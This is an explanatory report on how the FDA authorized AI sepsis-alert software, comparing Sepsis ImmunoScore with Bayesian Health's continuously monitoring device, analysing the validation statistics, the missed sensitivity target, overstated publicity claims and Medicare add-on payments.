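Law firms disagreed about how much FDA oversight had changed. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a more hands-off agency that will let companies sell more products without review. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental shift toward deregulation, which is correct for sepsis alerts.

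### Three routes to market, and the word "approved"

Companies that need the FDA's permission to sell a device can get it in three ways. Premarket approval is the strictest and applies to the highest-risk devices, such as many implants. The company has to supply clinical evidence that its own device is safe and effective.

The De Novo route is for low- or moderate-risk devices with nothing comparable already on sale. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a category and sets rules for later devices of that type. A company with a later device can then use the 510(k) route by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already legally sold, called the predicate.

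Nearly all AI medical devices go through the 510(k) route. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 691 that reached the market by the end of 2023. Of these, 668 had 510(k) clearance, 20 had De Novo authorization and three had premarket approval.

The FDA therefore "cleared" the Bayesian Health software but did not "approve" it, although HealthDay and 24x7 both used that word in their headlines. Approval is the strictest of the three routes. "Authorized" can be used for all of them.

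### Sepsis ImmunoScore

After September 2022, a company with a sepsis alert had a regulated device but no predicate. Prenosis, a Chicago company, was the first to receive authorization, for its Sepsis ImmunoScore. Its chief executive, Bobby Reddy Jr., said the company had to use the De Novo route because the FDA had not authorized any other AI diagnostic for sepsis, according to CLP's *Software for Rapid Sepsis Diagnosis Gets FDA De Novo Marketing Authorization*. According to the order from FDA (2024), the agency received the request on 5 May 2023 and granted it on 2 April 2024, 333 days later. The legal limit is 120 days.

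Clinicians order ImmunoScore, like a laboratory test, for adults in the emergency department or hospital who already have suspected sepsis and an order for a blood culture. It gives one result and does not monitor patients or send alerts. Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* (2024), a copy of the FDA's decision summary, lists the 22 inputs: age, six vital signs and 15 blood measurements. Twelve are required, including procalcitonin and C-reactive protein, two markers of infection or inflammation that the study hospitals did not measure routinely. If any of the twelve is still missing after three and a half hours, the software gives no score.

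The algorithm is a random forest, which averages the outputs of 1,000 decision trees, each fitted to a different random sample of the training patients. It produces one of four risk categories and a score from 0 to 100, which is not a percentage chance of sepsis.

Prenosis trained the algorithm on 2,366 patients and validated it on 746 others at three hospitals. Three physicians reviewed each patient's record, without seeing the score, to decide whether the patient had sepsis. The area under the curve was 0.81 (95% confidence interval, 0.76 to 0.86), above the target of 0.75. The table shows the 698 patients with a risk category.

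| Risk category | Patients | Had or developed sepsis within 24 hours | Died in the hospital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 232 | 7 (3%) | 0 |
| Medium | 157 | 20 (13%) | 3 (2%) |
| High | 276 | 101 (37%) | 24 (9%) |
| Very high | 33 | 23 (70%) | 6 (18%) |

If "high" and "very high" count as positive, the test caught 82% of sepsis cases, and 40% of its positive results were correct. It ranks patients reasonably well, but 59% of those without sepsis scored above "low." Prenosis had set that boundary to give a 50% false-positive rate, using doctors' existing over-prescription as its benchmark for acceptable error. In an earlier dataset, about half of patients without sepsis got antibiotics within three hours of a blood culture.

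The restriction to suspected patients makes a large difference to what a result means. Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues, in *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction*, give likelihood ratios of 0.1, 0.5, 2.1 and 8.3 for the four categories. A likelihood ratio shows how much a result changes the odds of disease:

$$\text{odds after the result} = \text{odds before the result} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

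About 22% of the validation patients had sepsis, or odds of 0.28. A "very high" result multiplies those odds by 8.3 to give 2.3, or a 70% chance of sepsis. If 3% of patients had sepsis, as when screening a whole hospital, the same result would mean only about a 20% chance, even if the multiplier stayed the same.

The validation has weaknesses. The FDA's summary describes the three hospitals as independent of those used to develop the algorithm, but it also lists two of them, which supplied half of the validation patients, as hospitals used for tuning. The physicians who judged the cases worked at the hospitals that had treated the patients, whereas the FDA recommends outside reviewers. Outside physicians rechecked 70 cases and agreed with the original judgments on 68, so the choice of reviewers probably made little difference.

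A larger limitation is that Prenosis calculated the scores afterwards, partly from frozen blood samples, so no doctor used them to treat these patients. The deaths in the table show that ImmunoScore can identify very sick people, but not whether using it saves lives.

### The special controls

The FDA's order created a category called "software device to aid in the prediction or diagnosis of sepsis." The category's definition allows for alarms, which ImmunoScore lacks, so it could also cover continuous monitors. The FDA placed the Bayesian Health software in this category (Innolitics, 2026).

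Every device in the category must meet a set of special controls. The company has to:

- test the software on representative patients who were not part of the training data, and justify how it decided who had sepsis
- report accuracy, including results by hospital and demographic group
- test what happens when inputs are missing or slightly wrong
- show that the intended users can operate the software safely and interpret its results correctly
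- state in the labeling that staff must not rely on the output alone
- monitor performance after the launch and tell users how the software is currently performing.

These rules require clinical performance testing for sepsis devices. *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, from the American Hospital Association, reports that 510(k) devices do not need clinical studies, which is true of most AI devices but not of these. The rules do not require companies to show that patients get treatment sooner or die less often, or to measure how often their software identifies sepsis before a doctor suspects it.

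### Breakthrough designation

Bayesian Health received Breakthrough Device designation in 2023, according to Healthcare Dive. FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program* describes a voluntary program for devices that offer more effective treatment or diagnosis of life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions. The designation gives a company closer contact with the agency during development and priority when it applies to sell the device.

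The designation reflects a device's promise but does not give permission to sell it. The device must still meet the ordinary standard for approval, De Novo or clearance. 24x7 says that several health systems deployed the technology in 2023 "under" the designation. The FDA did not clear it until about three years later, so "under" could wrongly suggest that it was already authorized.

### How many AI devices have evidence on outcomes

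Medical AI devices usually lack evidence on survival. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues examined every AI device that the FDA had authorized by 5 December 2025 (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, 2026). They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to trials in the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov. Twelve devices had results posted there, and three (0.2%) had a trial whose main endpoint was an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. The Bayesian Health clearance came too late to be included.

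These counts are probably too low. The team took trial numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summaries, which can't include trials that began after clearance. A separate search of published papers may have found some of these. The team did not search systematically for unregistered studies, and they classified trials by main endpoint, so a study of accuracy that also reported deaths would not count. The paper describes all 34 trials as prospective, but its table lists four as retrospective.

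Radiology accounts for 78% of the devices, and a mortality trial would often be impractical for software that measures a structure on a scan. Studies of accuracy are much more common. RAPS (2025), the site of a society for regulatory professionals, reports on a study that found clinical performance studies for 56% of 903 AI devices. But even if the figure of three were several times too low, only a tiny share of devices would have evidence on outcomes, which is a serious gap for software sold on the claim that it saves lives.

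### The argument over review

The history of the Epic Sepsis Model is a good argument for FDA review. Hospitals adopted the model based on Epic's own performance figures, and it did much worse in outside tests. Abulibdeh and colleagues use it as an example of the risks of weak evidence for cleared devices, but the FDA had not reviewed it. Under the special controls, Epic would have had to justify its definition of sepsis and report how the model performed in different hospitals. A single hospital would struggle to check these things itself.

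Clearance also helps sell a product. In its press release, which the news site BioSpace ran, Bayesian Health presents its clearance as "regulatory validation." That is reasonable as a statement about accuracy, but buyers may also think it confirms the claim about deaths.

The case against review is about time and cost. Developers change software often, and Abulibdeh and colleagues, who want stricter rules, acknowledge that a version may be obsolete by the time its trial ends. If an alert saves lives, patients go without it while its developer waits for permission. A small company may also run out of money before the FDA decides.

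Several hospitals were using the Bayesian Health software from 2023, before the FDA cleared it. This weakens the argument that review delays access, at least for sepsis tools. It also means that review offered little protection to the first patients the software monitored. Review burdened the company, but a check on accuracy seems worth that burden for a tool that raises urgent alerts across whole hospitals.

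Abulibdeh and colleagues would go further and require outcome trials with at least 2,000 participants after clearance. That minimum would be too low for sepsis. If 16% of patients die without an alert, a simple randomized trial would need roughly 4,500 patients with sepsis to have an 80% chance of detecting an 18% relative reduction in deaths.

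## What the FDA examined and decided, March 2025 to April 2026

The FDA received Bayesian Health's application on 6 March 2025 and cleared the device on 30 April 2026, according to the database entry in FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026). The review took 420 days, compared with 333 for Sepsis ImmunoScore, even though the FDA had to create a new device category for ImmunoScore and could reuse it here. The entry doesn't show how much of that time the agency spent waiting for answers from the company. The clearance letter refers to a submission that arrived on 27 April, three days before the decision. Suchi Saria said in MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health’s Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026) that the company had spent years working with the FDA on how to define sepsis, test the model in different hospitals, and assess missed cases and alert fatigue.

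The public record of the FDA's review (FDA, 2026) consists only of a clearance letter and a ten-page summary. In the letter, the FDA declares the device substantially equivalent to its predicate but gives no reasons. Bayesian Health wrote the summary under an FDA rule for applicants. The only public explanation of the 2026 decision is therefore the company's account, which the FDA accepted. For ImmunoScore, the FDA published a longer decision summary that includes its own concerns about the evidence.

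### Permitted use

The FDA cleared the software for adults in acute care, including observation units, general wards and intensive care, from their arrival at the emergency department or admission to the hospital until the end of the stay. The 115 inputs include vital signs, laboratory results, medications, earlier illnesses, procedures and requests for a specialist's opinion. Clinicians who see the "Sepsis Risk High" flag can open a page that summarizes the factors that may have contributed to it. The clearance summary describes no "medium" category, so a patient just below the threshold would look the same on the screen as one with hardly any risk.

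Bayesian Health has not validated the software in children, in patients in labor or on maternity units, in patients who had surgery in the previous 90 minutes, or in trauma patients whom staff have not yet stabilized. Childbirth, surgery and injury can all raise the pulse and the white-cell count without infection, so accuracy figures from other patients may not apply. But the permitted use doesn't exclude adults in these groups, so hospitals have to decide whether to switch off the alerts for them.

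The order that created the category (FDA (2024)) also excludes using sepsis software to monitor how patients respond to treatment. If a patient on antibiotics stops setting off alerts, staff should not take that as a sign of recovery.

### A continuous monitor and a one-time test

Bayesian Health named ImmunoScore as its predicate, although the two products differ in most practical respects.

| | ImmunoScore | The cleared device |
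| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | Adults with suspected sepsis and a blood culture order | Adults in acute care, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis |
| Timing | Once, when a clinician orders it | Throughout the stay, within an hour of new data |
| Inputs | Up to 22, including two special blood markers | 115, all from the ordinary record |
| Output | A score and one of four risk categories | "Sepsis Risk High" |
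| Intensive care | Not validated | Part of the permitted use |
| Sepsis in the validation study | About 22% of patients | About 3% of encounters |

To be substantially equivalent to its predicate, a new device must have the same intended use, and its technical differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. Bayesian Health argued that its software and the predicate both use an algorithm to help professionals assess the risk of sepsis within 24 hours, and that neither replaces a clinician's judgment. It acknowledged that its software monitors continuously, needs no blood culture order and covers patients not suspected of having sepsis. The FDA accepted its argument that these differences leave the intended use unchanged and raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

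The argument depends on defining the intended use broadly. In its decision summary for ImmunoScore, which Innolitics reproduces, the FDA states that the product is "not intended to be used as a continuous monitoring or alert system." ImmunoScore helps a doctor who already suspects sepsis decide how likely it is, while the Bayesian Health software is meant to prompt a doctor who does not yet suspect sepsis to consider it.

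The FDA's 2024 order partly supports the company's argument, because the four kinds of risk it lists for the whole category apply to both products. The algorithm may put a patient in the wrong risk group, it may work badly for some patients or hospitals, users may misread it or rely on it too much, and data may be missing or wrong. But the order doesn't list alert fatigue, which is a central problem for software that monitors every patient all day and a minor one for a test that a doctor orders once. Saria says the company examined that risk with the FDA. The summary reports how many alerts there were but not how staff responded to them.

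### How the study decided who had sepsis

The application included software tests as well as a clinical study. Bayesian Health checked the code, the security and whether users understood the display. It also altered the inputs slightly to simulate measurement errors and removed some of them to simulate gaps in the record. According to the summary, the software performed as intended, but the summary gives no figures for these tests.

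The clinical study covered 7,732 encounters with 7,298 adults at four American hospitals, including academic, urban and suburban ones. It included patients consecutively, so no one could pick out easy cases. The summary describes this population as representative of patients and hospital practices across the United States, which is a strong claim to base on four hospitals. It doesn't name the hospitals or state whether any of them helped develop the software. The FDA's rules require test data to be separate from training data, but both can come from the same hospital.

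The study identified sepsis in two steps. First, a computer program searched each record for signs of infection and of the organ dysfunction that sepsis causes, using criteria that infectious-disease physicians had set in advance. It labeled encounters without such signs as clearly free of sepsis. Physicians then reviewed the rest and decided whether each patient had sepsis and, if so, when it began. The study included 233 encounters with sepsis, about 3% of the total.

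This is a sensible way to avoid reading thousands of records of patients who were unlikely to have sepsis, and physician review is a better standard than the automated criteria in the 2022 studies. But the results still depend on how accurately the program ruled out sepsis in the first step. If it wrongly cleared some patients with sepsis, any of them who got no alert would be counted as correctly unflagged instead of missed. If even one in 500 of the 6,715 encounters that the study counted as correctly unflagged did involve sepsis, that would add 13 missed cases and lower the sensitivity from 79.4% to about 75%.

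The program and the alert software also share a weakness, since both depend on what staff wrote down. If nobody examined a patient closely, the record may have no lactate result, no culture and few vital signs. The program may then find no sign of organ dysfunction, and the alert software may not raise an alert.

As a safeguard, physicians also reviewed some of the encounters that the program had ruled out as sepsis, without knowing the program's labels. The summary does not give the result of this check. The ImmunoScore document reports how often reviewers agreed when they judged a sample of cases again, and makes clear that they did not see the software's score. The Bayesian Health summary mentions only that physicians were blinded to the program's labels, so it is unclear whether they could see the alerts. A reviewer who knew about an alert might more readily decide that a doubtful case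 was sepsis.

### What counted as a correct alert

An alert counted as correct if it came within 24 hours of sepsis onset, as judged by the physicians. The window seems to extend 24 hours on each side of onset, because the definition of a missed case refers to the 24 hours before or after. Some passages refer instead to "the 24 hours surrounding" onset, which could mean 12 hours on each side.

If a patient's sepsis began at noon on Tuesday, an alert at 6 a.m. that day is six hours early and counts as correct. Under the wider reading, an alert at 10 a.m. on Wednesday also counts as correct, although the patient's organs have been failing for 22 hours by then. If the only alert came on Sunday evening, the case counts as missed in the study.

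The study's sensitivity counts first alerts that came after onset as well as those that came before. A late alert can still be valuable if no one has noticed the problem, but it isn't a prediction. The summary doesn't give the number of late first alerts among the 185 cases the software caught. If it were a third, to take a hypothetical figure, the software would have given advance warning in about 123 of 233 cases, or 53%.

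The FDA's document for ImmunoScore does separate patients who already had sepsis when the result came from those who developed it afterward. Of 151 patients with sepsis, 99 were in the first group and 52 in the second. With "high" and "very high" results counted as positive, ImmunoScore caught 86% of the first group and 75% of the second, so it was less sensitive for predicting sepsis than for detecting it. A similar split would matter more for software that hospitals buy for early warning, and the study had the data for one because the physicians had assigned onset times.

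Even that split would not show whether the alert came before the clinician acted, which is the comparison that matters most to a hospital. An alert three hours before organ dysfunction achieves little if the doctor has already ordered antibiotics. The summary doesn't report when clinicians first suspected sepsis or first ordered antibiotics. The company's press release, which BioSpace ran, calls the software the first cleared product "to flag sepsis before clinical suspicion." The FDA did clear it for use on patients who are not suspected of having sepsis, but the published results don't show how often it flagged such patients before a doctor suspected anything.

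The summary doesn't report deaths or any other effect on patients. The study measured the software's accuracy, so it could not have shown whether patients do better in a hospital that uses it.

### The counts

The published fractions are enough to reconstruct the results for encounters.

| Encounters | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert counted by the study | 185 | 784 | 969 |
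| No alert counted | 48 | 6,715 | 6,763 |
| Total | 233 | 7,499 | 7,732 |

The system gave a counted alert in 185 of the 233 encounters with sepsis, a sensitivity of 79.4% (95% confidence interval, 74.2% to 84.6%). It gave no counted alert in 6,715 of the 7,499 encounters without sepsis, a specificity of 89.5% (88.8% to 90.2%). Of the 969 encounters with a counted alert, 185, or about 19%, involved sepsis. The true number of patients with an alert could be slightly higher, because some of the 48 missed cases may have had alerts outside the window.

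The result is worse when measured by individual alerts. Of the software's 1,895 alerts, 221 (11.7%, interval 10.0% to 13.2%) were on a patient with sepsis and within the window. The other 1,674 include alerts on patients who did have sepsis, but more than a day too early or too late. For every 100 encounters, staff would get about 25 alerts, three of them correct.

The software missed 48 cases of sepsis, about one in five. Neri Cohen of Bayesian Health said in the press release that "missing a single case is catastrophic," but every tool of this kind misses some. How much harm the misses could do depends on how ill those patients were. The FDA's document on ImmunoScore addresses this question because the agency worried that a low score might delay treatment. Of the 27 patients with sepsis whom ImmunoScore had rated "low" or "medium," one (3.7%) died in the hospital, compared with 12.8% of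 all patients with sepsis, so the test tended to miss milder cases. No such analysis appears for the Bayesian Health software. It may also miss mainly mild cases, but clinicians who used TREWS were worse at recognizing sepsis without its familiar signs, and an algorithm could have the same difficulty.

The summary reports no statistically significant differences in performance by race, gender, age or ethnicity. With 233 cases, the study could have detected only large differences. In a group with 40 cases, the estimate of sensitivity would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Differences between hospitals are at least as important, because the Epic Sepsis Model performed so unevenly across them. The FDA's rules require an analysis by study site, but the public summary doesn't include it.

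### The target for sensitivity

Before the study, the company set a target: the lower end of the 95% confidence interval had to be above 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. The lower end for specificity was 88.8%, well above the target. Sensitivity missed the target, with an estimate just under 80% and a lower end of 74.2%.

A target for the lower end of the confidence interval is much harder to meet than one for the estimate. To meet it with 233 sepsis cases, the software would have had to catch about 198 (85%), 13 more than it did. If its true sensitivity was 82%, the figure for TREWS between 2018 and 2020, a study of this size had only about a one-in-seven chance of meeting the target. For a good chance, the company would have needed roughly 2,900 sepsis cases or an algorithm with a true sensitivity of about 86%. The company either expected the new version to do better than TREWS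 or planned too small a study.

The interval of 74.2% to 84.6% includes the earlier result of 82%, so the failure doesn't show that the software got worse at finding sepsis. But the new result also doesn't show that the true sensitivity is at least 80%, which was the purpose of the target.

The summary states that the device did not meet the criterion and that "the totality of device performance, including flag-level performance," established its equivalence to ImmunoScore. Flag-level performance here means the share of alerts that were correct, which was 11.7%. According to the summary, that figure is equivalent to ImmunoScore's performance after accounting for the fact that far fewer patients in the new study had sepsis.

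The adjustment for prevalence is legitimate, though the result sounds odd at first because 40% of ImmunoScore's "high" and "very high" results were correct. The summary doesn't show its calculation, but one simple way to make the comparison is to calculate how much a positive result changes the odds of sepsis.

| | Sepsis before the result | Sepsis after a positive result | Change in odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
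| ImmunoScore, "high" or "very high" | 22% | 40% | 2.4 times |
| Bayesian Health, each alert | 3% | 11.7% | 4.2 times |
| Bayesian Health, each encounter with an alert | 3% | 19% | 7.6 times |

The Bayesian Health software does better than its predicate by this measure, but the comparison favors it because the patients without sepsis were so different in the two studies. Everyone in the ImmunoScore study was ill enough for a doctor to order a blood culture, and many of those without sepsis had something that resembled it. The Bayesian Health study included everyone who came to the emergency department, even people with broken wrists, whom any reasonable algorithm can rule out. Only testing both products on the same patients would show which is better at telling sepsis apart from similar illnesses.

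The summary also includes no target for the share of individual alerts that had to be correct, so it is hard to know what result would have counted as a failure. Companies set targets in advance so that nobody can choose a favorable measure after seeing the results. The FDA's rules require a clinical justification for performance goals in this category. If there was a clinical reason to require 80%, there should also be one for accepting less, but the summary doesn't include it.

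### Whether the 2022 evidence applies to this version

Medical Device Network reported that the FDA cleared the software based on the results of the 2022 study in *Nature Medicine*. The FDA's summary doesn't mention that study, or TREWS by name, and its clinical section describes only the four-hospital validation. Healthcare Dive reported more carefully, taking the list of inputs from the summary and attributing the claim of 18% fewer deaths to the company.

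The cleared device descends from TREWS, but its listed inputs are different. TREWS used clinicians' notes, which the FDA's summary doesn't mention. The closest listed input is the patient's complaint, usually a few words that staff record when the patient arrives at the emergency department. Notes can contain information that appears nowhere else, such as a relative's remark that the patient has been confused since morning. They can also show that a doctor already suspects sepsis, so a model without them might depend less on the doctor's judgment.

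Other inputs could also reveal that clinicians already suspect an infection. A request for an infectious-disease specialist, for example, strongly suggests it. The developers of TREWS deliberately left out antibiotics, but the summary lists "medications" without specifying which ones. If the cleared device uses antibiotic orders, as the original Epic model did, some of its correct alerts will be for patients whom doctors were already treating. This is another reason the missing comparison with clinicians' suspicion matters.

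The cleared device also raised alerts nearly twice as often as TREWS, in at least 12.5% of the encounters in its study, compared with 6.7% for TREWS between 2018 and 2020. The two studies defined sepsis differently, but the overall alert rate doesn't depend on the definition. By each study's own labels, TREWS raised false alerts for about 5% of encounters without sepsis, and the cleared device for 10.5%. At the sepsis prevalence in the TREWS study, about 14% of the encounters the cleared device flagged would involve sepsis, compared with 25% for TREWS.

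There are several possible explanations. The patients in the new study may have been sicker, or the company may have set a lower threshold. The cleared device may also send alerts before there is any sign of organ dysfunction, since the FDA cleared it to predict sepsis up to 24 hours ahead. The version of TREWS that Henry and colleagues studied in their interviews held back each alert until there was such a sign. Earlier alerts would be a real gain, but they would give clinicians less to verify at the bedside.

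These differences affect the claim about deaths more than the claim about accuracy. The 2022 result depended on which patients TREWS flagged, when it flagged them, and how willing clinicians were to respond. A version with different inputs and twice as many alerts could change all three. The earlier evidence makes it plausible that hospital staff will use the new version, because the basic design is similar, with a flag in the record and a page that explains it. But the estimate of 18% fewer deaths already had serious weaknesses as evidence about TREWS. The summary includes no evidence that the estimate applies to the cleared device, such as a comparison of the two versions on the same patients.

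### Monitoring and later changes

A sepsis model can become less accurate after launch, for example because a hospital changes its laboratory equipment or a new virus changes which patients come in. The FDA's rules require Bayesian Health to have a monitoring plan. The plan tracks performance for encounters and for individual alerts, and calls for investigating any decline and taking corrective action if necessary. The public summary doesn't specify how often the company will measure performance, how large a decline would require action, or who will decide which patients had sepsis.

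Accuracy is harder to measure in live use than it was in the study, because an alert can change the outcome it predicts. If an alert leads a doctor to treat an infection early and the patient never develops organ dysfunction, a reviewer would find no sepsis and count a useful alert as false. An alert may also lead to a blood test that reveals mild organ dysfunction nobody would otherwise have found, so the alert would count as correct. Measured accuracy could therefore rise or fall without any change in the software. Under the plan, the company must also inform users, but the rules for the category don't require it to publish the results.

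The database entry shows that the FDA did not authorize a predetermined change control plan. An authorized plan describes future changes to an algorithm and how the company will test them, and allows the company to make those changes without a new application. Bayesian Health must instead assess each change against FDA guidance and submit a new 510(k) application if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining the model on new patients could easily be such a change. The company makes the initial decision about whether a change needs an application, but the FDA reminds it in the clearance letter to review, approve and document every design change, including those that don't need one.

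The company's press release describes its wider platform as "a single, continuously learning system," but the cleared algorithm may not retrain itself on the ward. This restriction means that improvements will reach patients more slowly. It also means that the figures of 79.4% and 89.5% apply to a fairly stable product, as long as hospitals use the same threshold as in the study. The developers of TREWS set a separate threshold for each hospital, and the summary doesn't state whether the cleared device allows this.

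### Whether the decision was reasonable

The first argument for clearing the software is that many hospitals would otherwise have kept using sepsis alerts that no regulator had checked, some of which performed very badly. This software was tested in a study of consecutive patients, including those nobody suspected of having sepsis, and physicians judged the difficult cases. The specificity estimate was precise and well above its target.

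The missed target is also less serious for an additional alert than it would be for a test that doctors use to rule out sepsis. When the software stays silent about a patient with sepsis, the patient gets the care that they would have had without it, provided that staff don't take the silence as reassurance. Insisting on the target could even have made the product worse. The company had specificity to spare, so it could have lowered the threshold to catch more cases. If catching 198 cases instead of 185 had cost five points of specificity, about 375 more patients without sepsis would have set off alerts, and the share of flagged encounters with sepsis would have fallen from 19% to about 15%. Few nurses would have thanked the FDA for that. (A new threshold would also have needed a new test, because a threshold chosen to fit one group of patients will look better on that group than on others.)

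The software's main selling point is that it finds sepsis early, but the published evidence doesn't show how early. This is a bigger gap than a shortfall in sensitivity. The study recorded when sepsis began and when the alerts came, and the FDA had published an analysis by timing for ImmunoScore two years earlier. Hospitals also can't tell from the summary how much the results varied between the four sites or how well the computer screening worked.

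Clearance was defensible for a tool that only advises, and the device is accurate enough to be useful to a hospital. But the published explanation does not include the FDA's reasons for clearing the device even though it missed its target. Saria told MedCity News that people mistake clearance for the ceiling when it is "only the floor," and that a tool won't improve outcomes unless it changes what clinicians do.

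The floor also matters for other companies. Bayesian Health had to compare its software with a one-time test because the FDA had not cleared any continuous sepsis monitor before. The next company with such a monitor can name the Bayesian Health device as its predicate and cite that device's sensitivity of 79.4%, which includes alerts after onset, as a precedent.

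## Announcement, Medicare payment and hospital use since May 2026

Bayesian Health and Johns Hopkins University both announced the clearance on 12 May 2026, twelve days after the FDA's decision. Three days later, epocrates relayed the university's version to clinicians in *FDA clears first AI tool to flag sepsis before clinicians can* (2026). The page is labeled "Journal Article Synopsis," but the only source it lists is the university's announcement.

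According to epocrates, the system has detected sepsis 2 to 48 hours earlier in dozens of hospitals, "with a corresponding 18% reduction in sepsis mortality." The 18% figure comes from the 2022 study of five hospitals, which did not link the difference in deaths to detecting sepsis 2 to 48 hours earlier. The epocrates page also lists clinicians' notes among the inputs, as if the cleared device were the same as TREWS.

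### The first continuous monitor with clearance

Abulibdeh and colleagues counted 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by early December 2025, so some of the publicity was wrong to call the system one of the first AI-based medical tools to get clearance. The FDA had also authorized other sepsis software, Sepsis ImmunoScore, two years earlier.

The company's claim is narrower and holds up. In a press release that Health IT Outcomes ran, the company calls its device the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to receive 510(k) clearance. According to the release, the sepsis products the FDA had already cleared, whether blood tests or risk scores, need a clinician to suspect sepsis first. Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* reproduces the new device's permitted use, which describes the device as "continuously monitoring."

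The claim applies only to clearance, because hospitals had already run continuous sepsis monitors for years, including Epic's model, COMPOSER and TREWS itself. The epocrates headline goes beyond the evidence, because the published results don't show how often the software recognized sepsis before clinicians did.

The FDA's summary has no results from the bedside, but in Healthcare Brew's *Bayesian Health gets FDA clearance for sepsis monitor*, Suchi Saria said the clearance validates decades of work proving that a solution "works not just on paper but at the bedside." That doesn't fit well with her remark to MedCity News that clearance is "only the floor," which is closer to the record. She also told MedCity News that any AI tool affecting patient care should face this level of scrutiny, even if it never goes through the regulatory process.

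### Where 764,707 encounters comes from

In its release, the company attributes the 18% to a 2022 study "spanning 764,707 patient encounters (17,538 with sepsis)." The published study reports fewer, with 590,736 monitored encounters, 13,680 of them with sepsis. The company's larger totals aren't a new count, since Scientific American gave the same totals in rounded form in 2022.

The extra encounters are probably ones that the researchers excluded before their main count. Sepsis was about equally common in the company's total (2.3%), the published count (2.3%) and the extra encounters (2.2%). The rates would be similar if the researchers had excluded encounters for reasons unrelated to sepsis, but also if the company had counted a longer period.

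The discrepancy between the totals matters less than it seems because the researchers based the claim about deaths on 6,877 encounters, less than 1% of 764,707. MedCity News made the evidence sound even broader by reporting studies of about 750,000 patients, although one patient can have several encounters.

The "high provider adoption (89%)" in the release matches the share of flagged encounters in which a clinician entered an evaluation, not the share of clinicians who used the tool. The release's "1 in 3 cases were physician confirmed" matches the 10,644 encounters with a confirmed alert out of 31,591 with any alert. This measures how often clinicians agreed with TREWS, not how often its alerts were correct. For the product that hospitals can now buy, alerts were correct 11.7% of the time.

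### How the add-on payment works

Medicare pays a hospital a fixed amount for each inpatient stay. The amount depends on the patient's diagnosis-related group (DRG), a category based on diagnosis and treatment. If a hospital starts using a costly new device, the fixed payment doesn't rise until Medicare has bills that reflect the new cost and recalculates its rates, which takes two or three years. The new technology add-on payment is meant to cover part of the cost in the meantime.

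HFMA's *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026), from an association of hospital finance managers, sets out the calculation. For most technologies, Medicare pays the hospital 65% of the technology's cost or 65% of the hospital's loss on the stay, whichever is less:

$$\text{add-on} = 0.65 \times \min(C,\ S - D)$$

Here *C* is the cost of the technology, *S* is the hospital's cost for the whole stay, and *D* is the DRG payment. If the stay cost less than the DRG payment, Medicare pays no add-on.

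The maximum add-on for the Bayesian Health device is $61.84. The *FY2027 IPPS Final Rule Detailed Summary* explains that the maximum for another AI product is 65% of its average cost. If the same percentage applies here, the device's average cost is about $95 per patient. If Medicare pays $12,000 for a stay that cost the hospital $11,500, the hospital gets nothing extra for using the software. If the stay cost $12,040, the add-on is 65% of the $40 difference, or $26. At any cost above about $12,095, the hospital gets the full $61.84.

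The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, published the rule on 4 August 2026, according to its *FY 2027 IPPS Final Rule Home Page* (2026). Bayesian Health (2026) announced the payment on 2 September, and it became available on 1 October, when the fiscal year began. CMS treats the device as new from 30 April 2026, the day it was cleared. Current CMS policy allows add-on payments in any fiscal year that starts before the third anniversary of that date, so hospitals could receive them until the end of September 2029. CMS sets the amount each year.

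To claim the add-on payment, a hospital has to report the billing code XEZZXJC. datalabs.health's *ICD-10 Code Detailed Page* gives the code's title as "High Dimensional Mixture-of-Experts Computer-aided Assessment of Inflammatory Response and Organ Function," followed by the purpose, notification and triage. The title suggests that the cleared device still uses the mixture of experts from TREWS. It also refers to an assessment, and the software assesses every patient it monitors. Only about one encounter in eight had an alert in the FDA's study, so if hospitals may report the code for every monitored patient, most of the add-on payments will be for patients who never had an alert.

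### What a subscription costs per patient

The payment system suits a stent or a drug better than software. A hospital uses a stent, which has its own price, on one patient, but a software subscription covers the whole hospital, so the cost per patient depends on how many patients share it. HFMA reports that CMS asked for advice on this after several companies with subscription products applied. One commenter opposed add-on payments for software that hospitals buy as part of an organization-wide investment in their records. Another wanted clear rules for establishing the cost of AI products. CMS left its cost-reporting rules unchanged for now, but may later require companies to update their cost figures every year.

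The maximum payment depends heavily on the figures a company submits, as another AI product in the same rule shows. InVision Precision Cardiac Amyloid looks for a rare heart disease in ultrasound videos. CMS first proposed a maximum of $162.50, which implies a cost of $250 per patient. The company then submitted a new estimate of $3,500, citing the rarity of the disease, the value to patients and the price of computing, and CMS raised the maximum to $2,275. The sepsis software monitors nearly all patients, which spreads its cost over many people and helps explain why its maximum is the lowest of the 16 Breakthrough devices that CMS approved for the first time this year.

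The sums are also small for Medicare. CMS (2026) expects its extra payments for new technologies to rise by about $779 million in fiscal 2027. A million stays at the full $61.84 each would account for only about $62 million of that.

### The easier route for Breakthrough devices

To get the add-on, a technology normally must be new, be used in costly cases, and be a substantial clinical improvement over what is already available. A company can show that improvement through better outcomes, such as fewer deaths, or through earlier diagnosis than existing methods allow. Earlier diagnosis counts only "with evidence that the detection or early detection affects the management of the patient."

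CMS doesn't require devices with the FDA's Breakthrough designation to pass its test of clinical improvement. It also treats them as not substantially similar to existing technology, so they can count as new even if a similar older product exists. The Bayesian Health device could therefore qualify as new for Medicare three months after the FDA had found it substantially equivalent to ImmunoScore, because the two agencies apply different definitions. Under these rules, neither agency tested whether the device improves on existing sepsis alerts.

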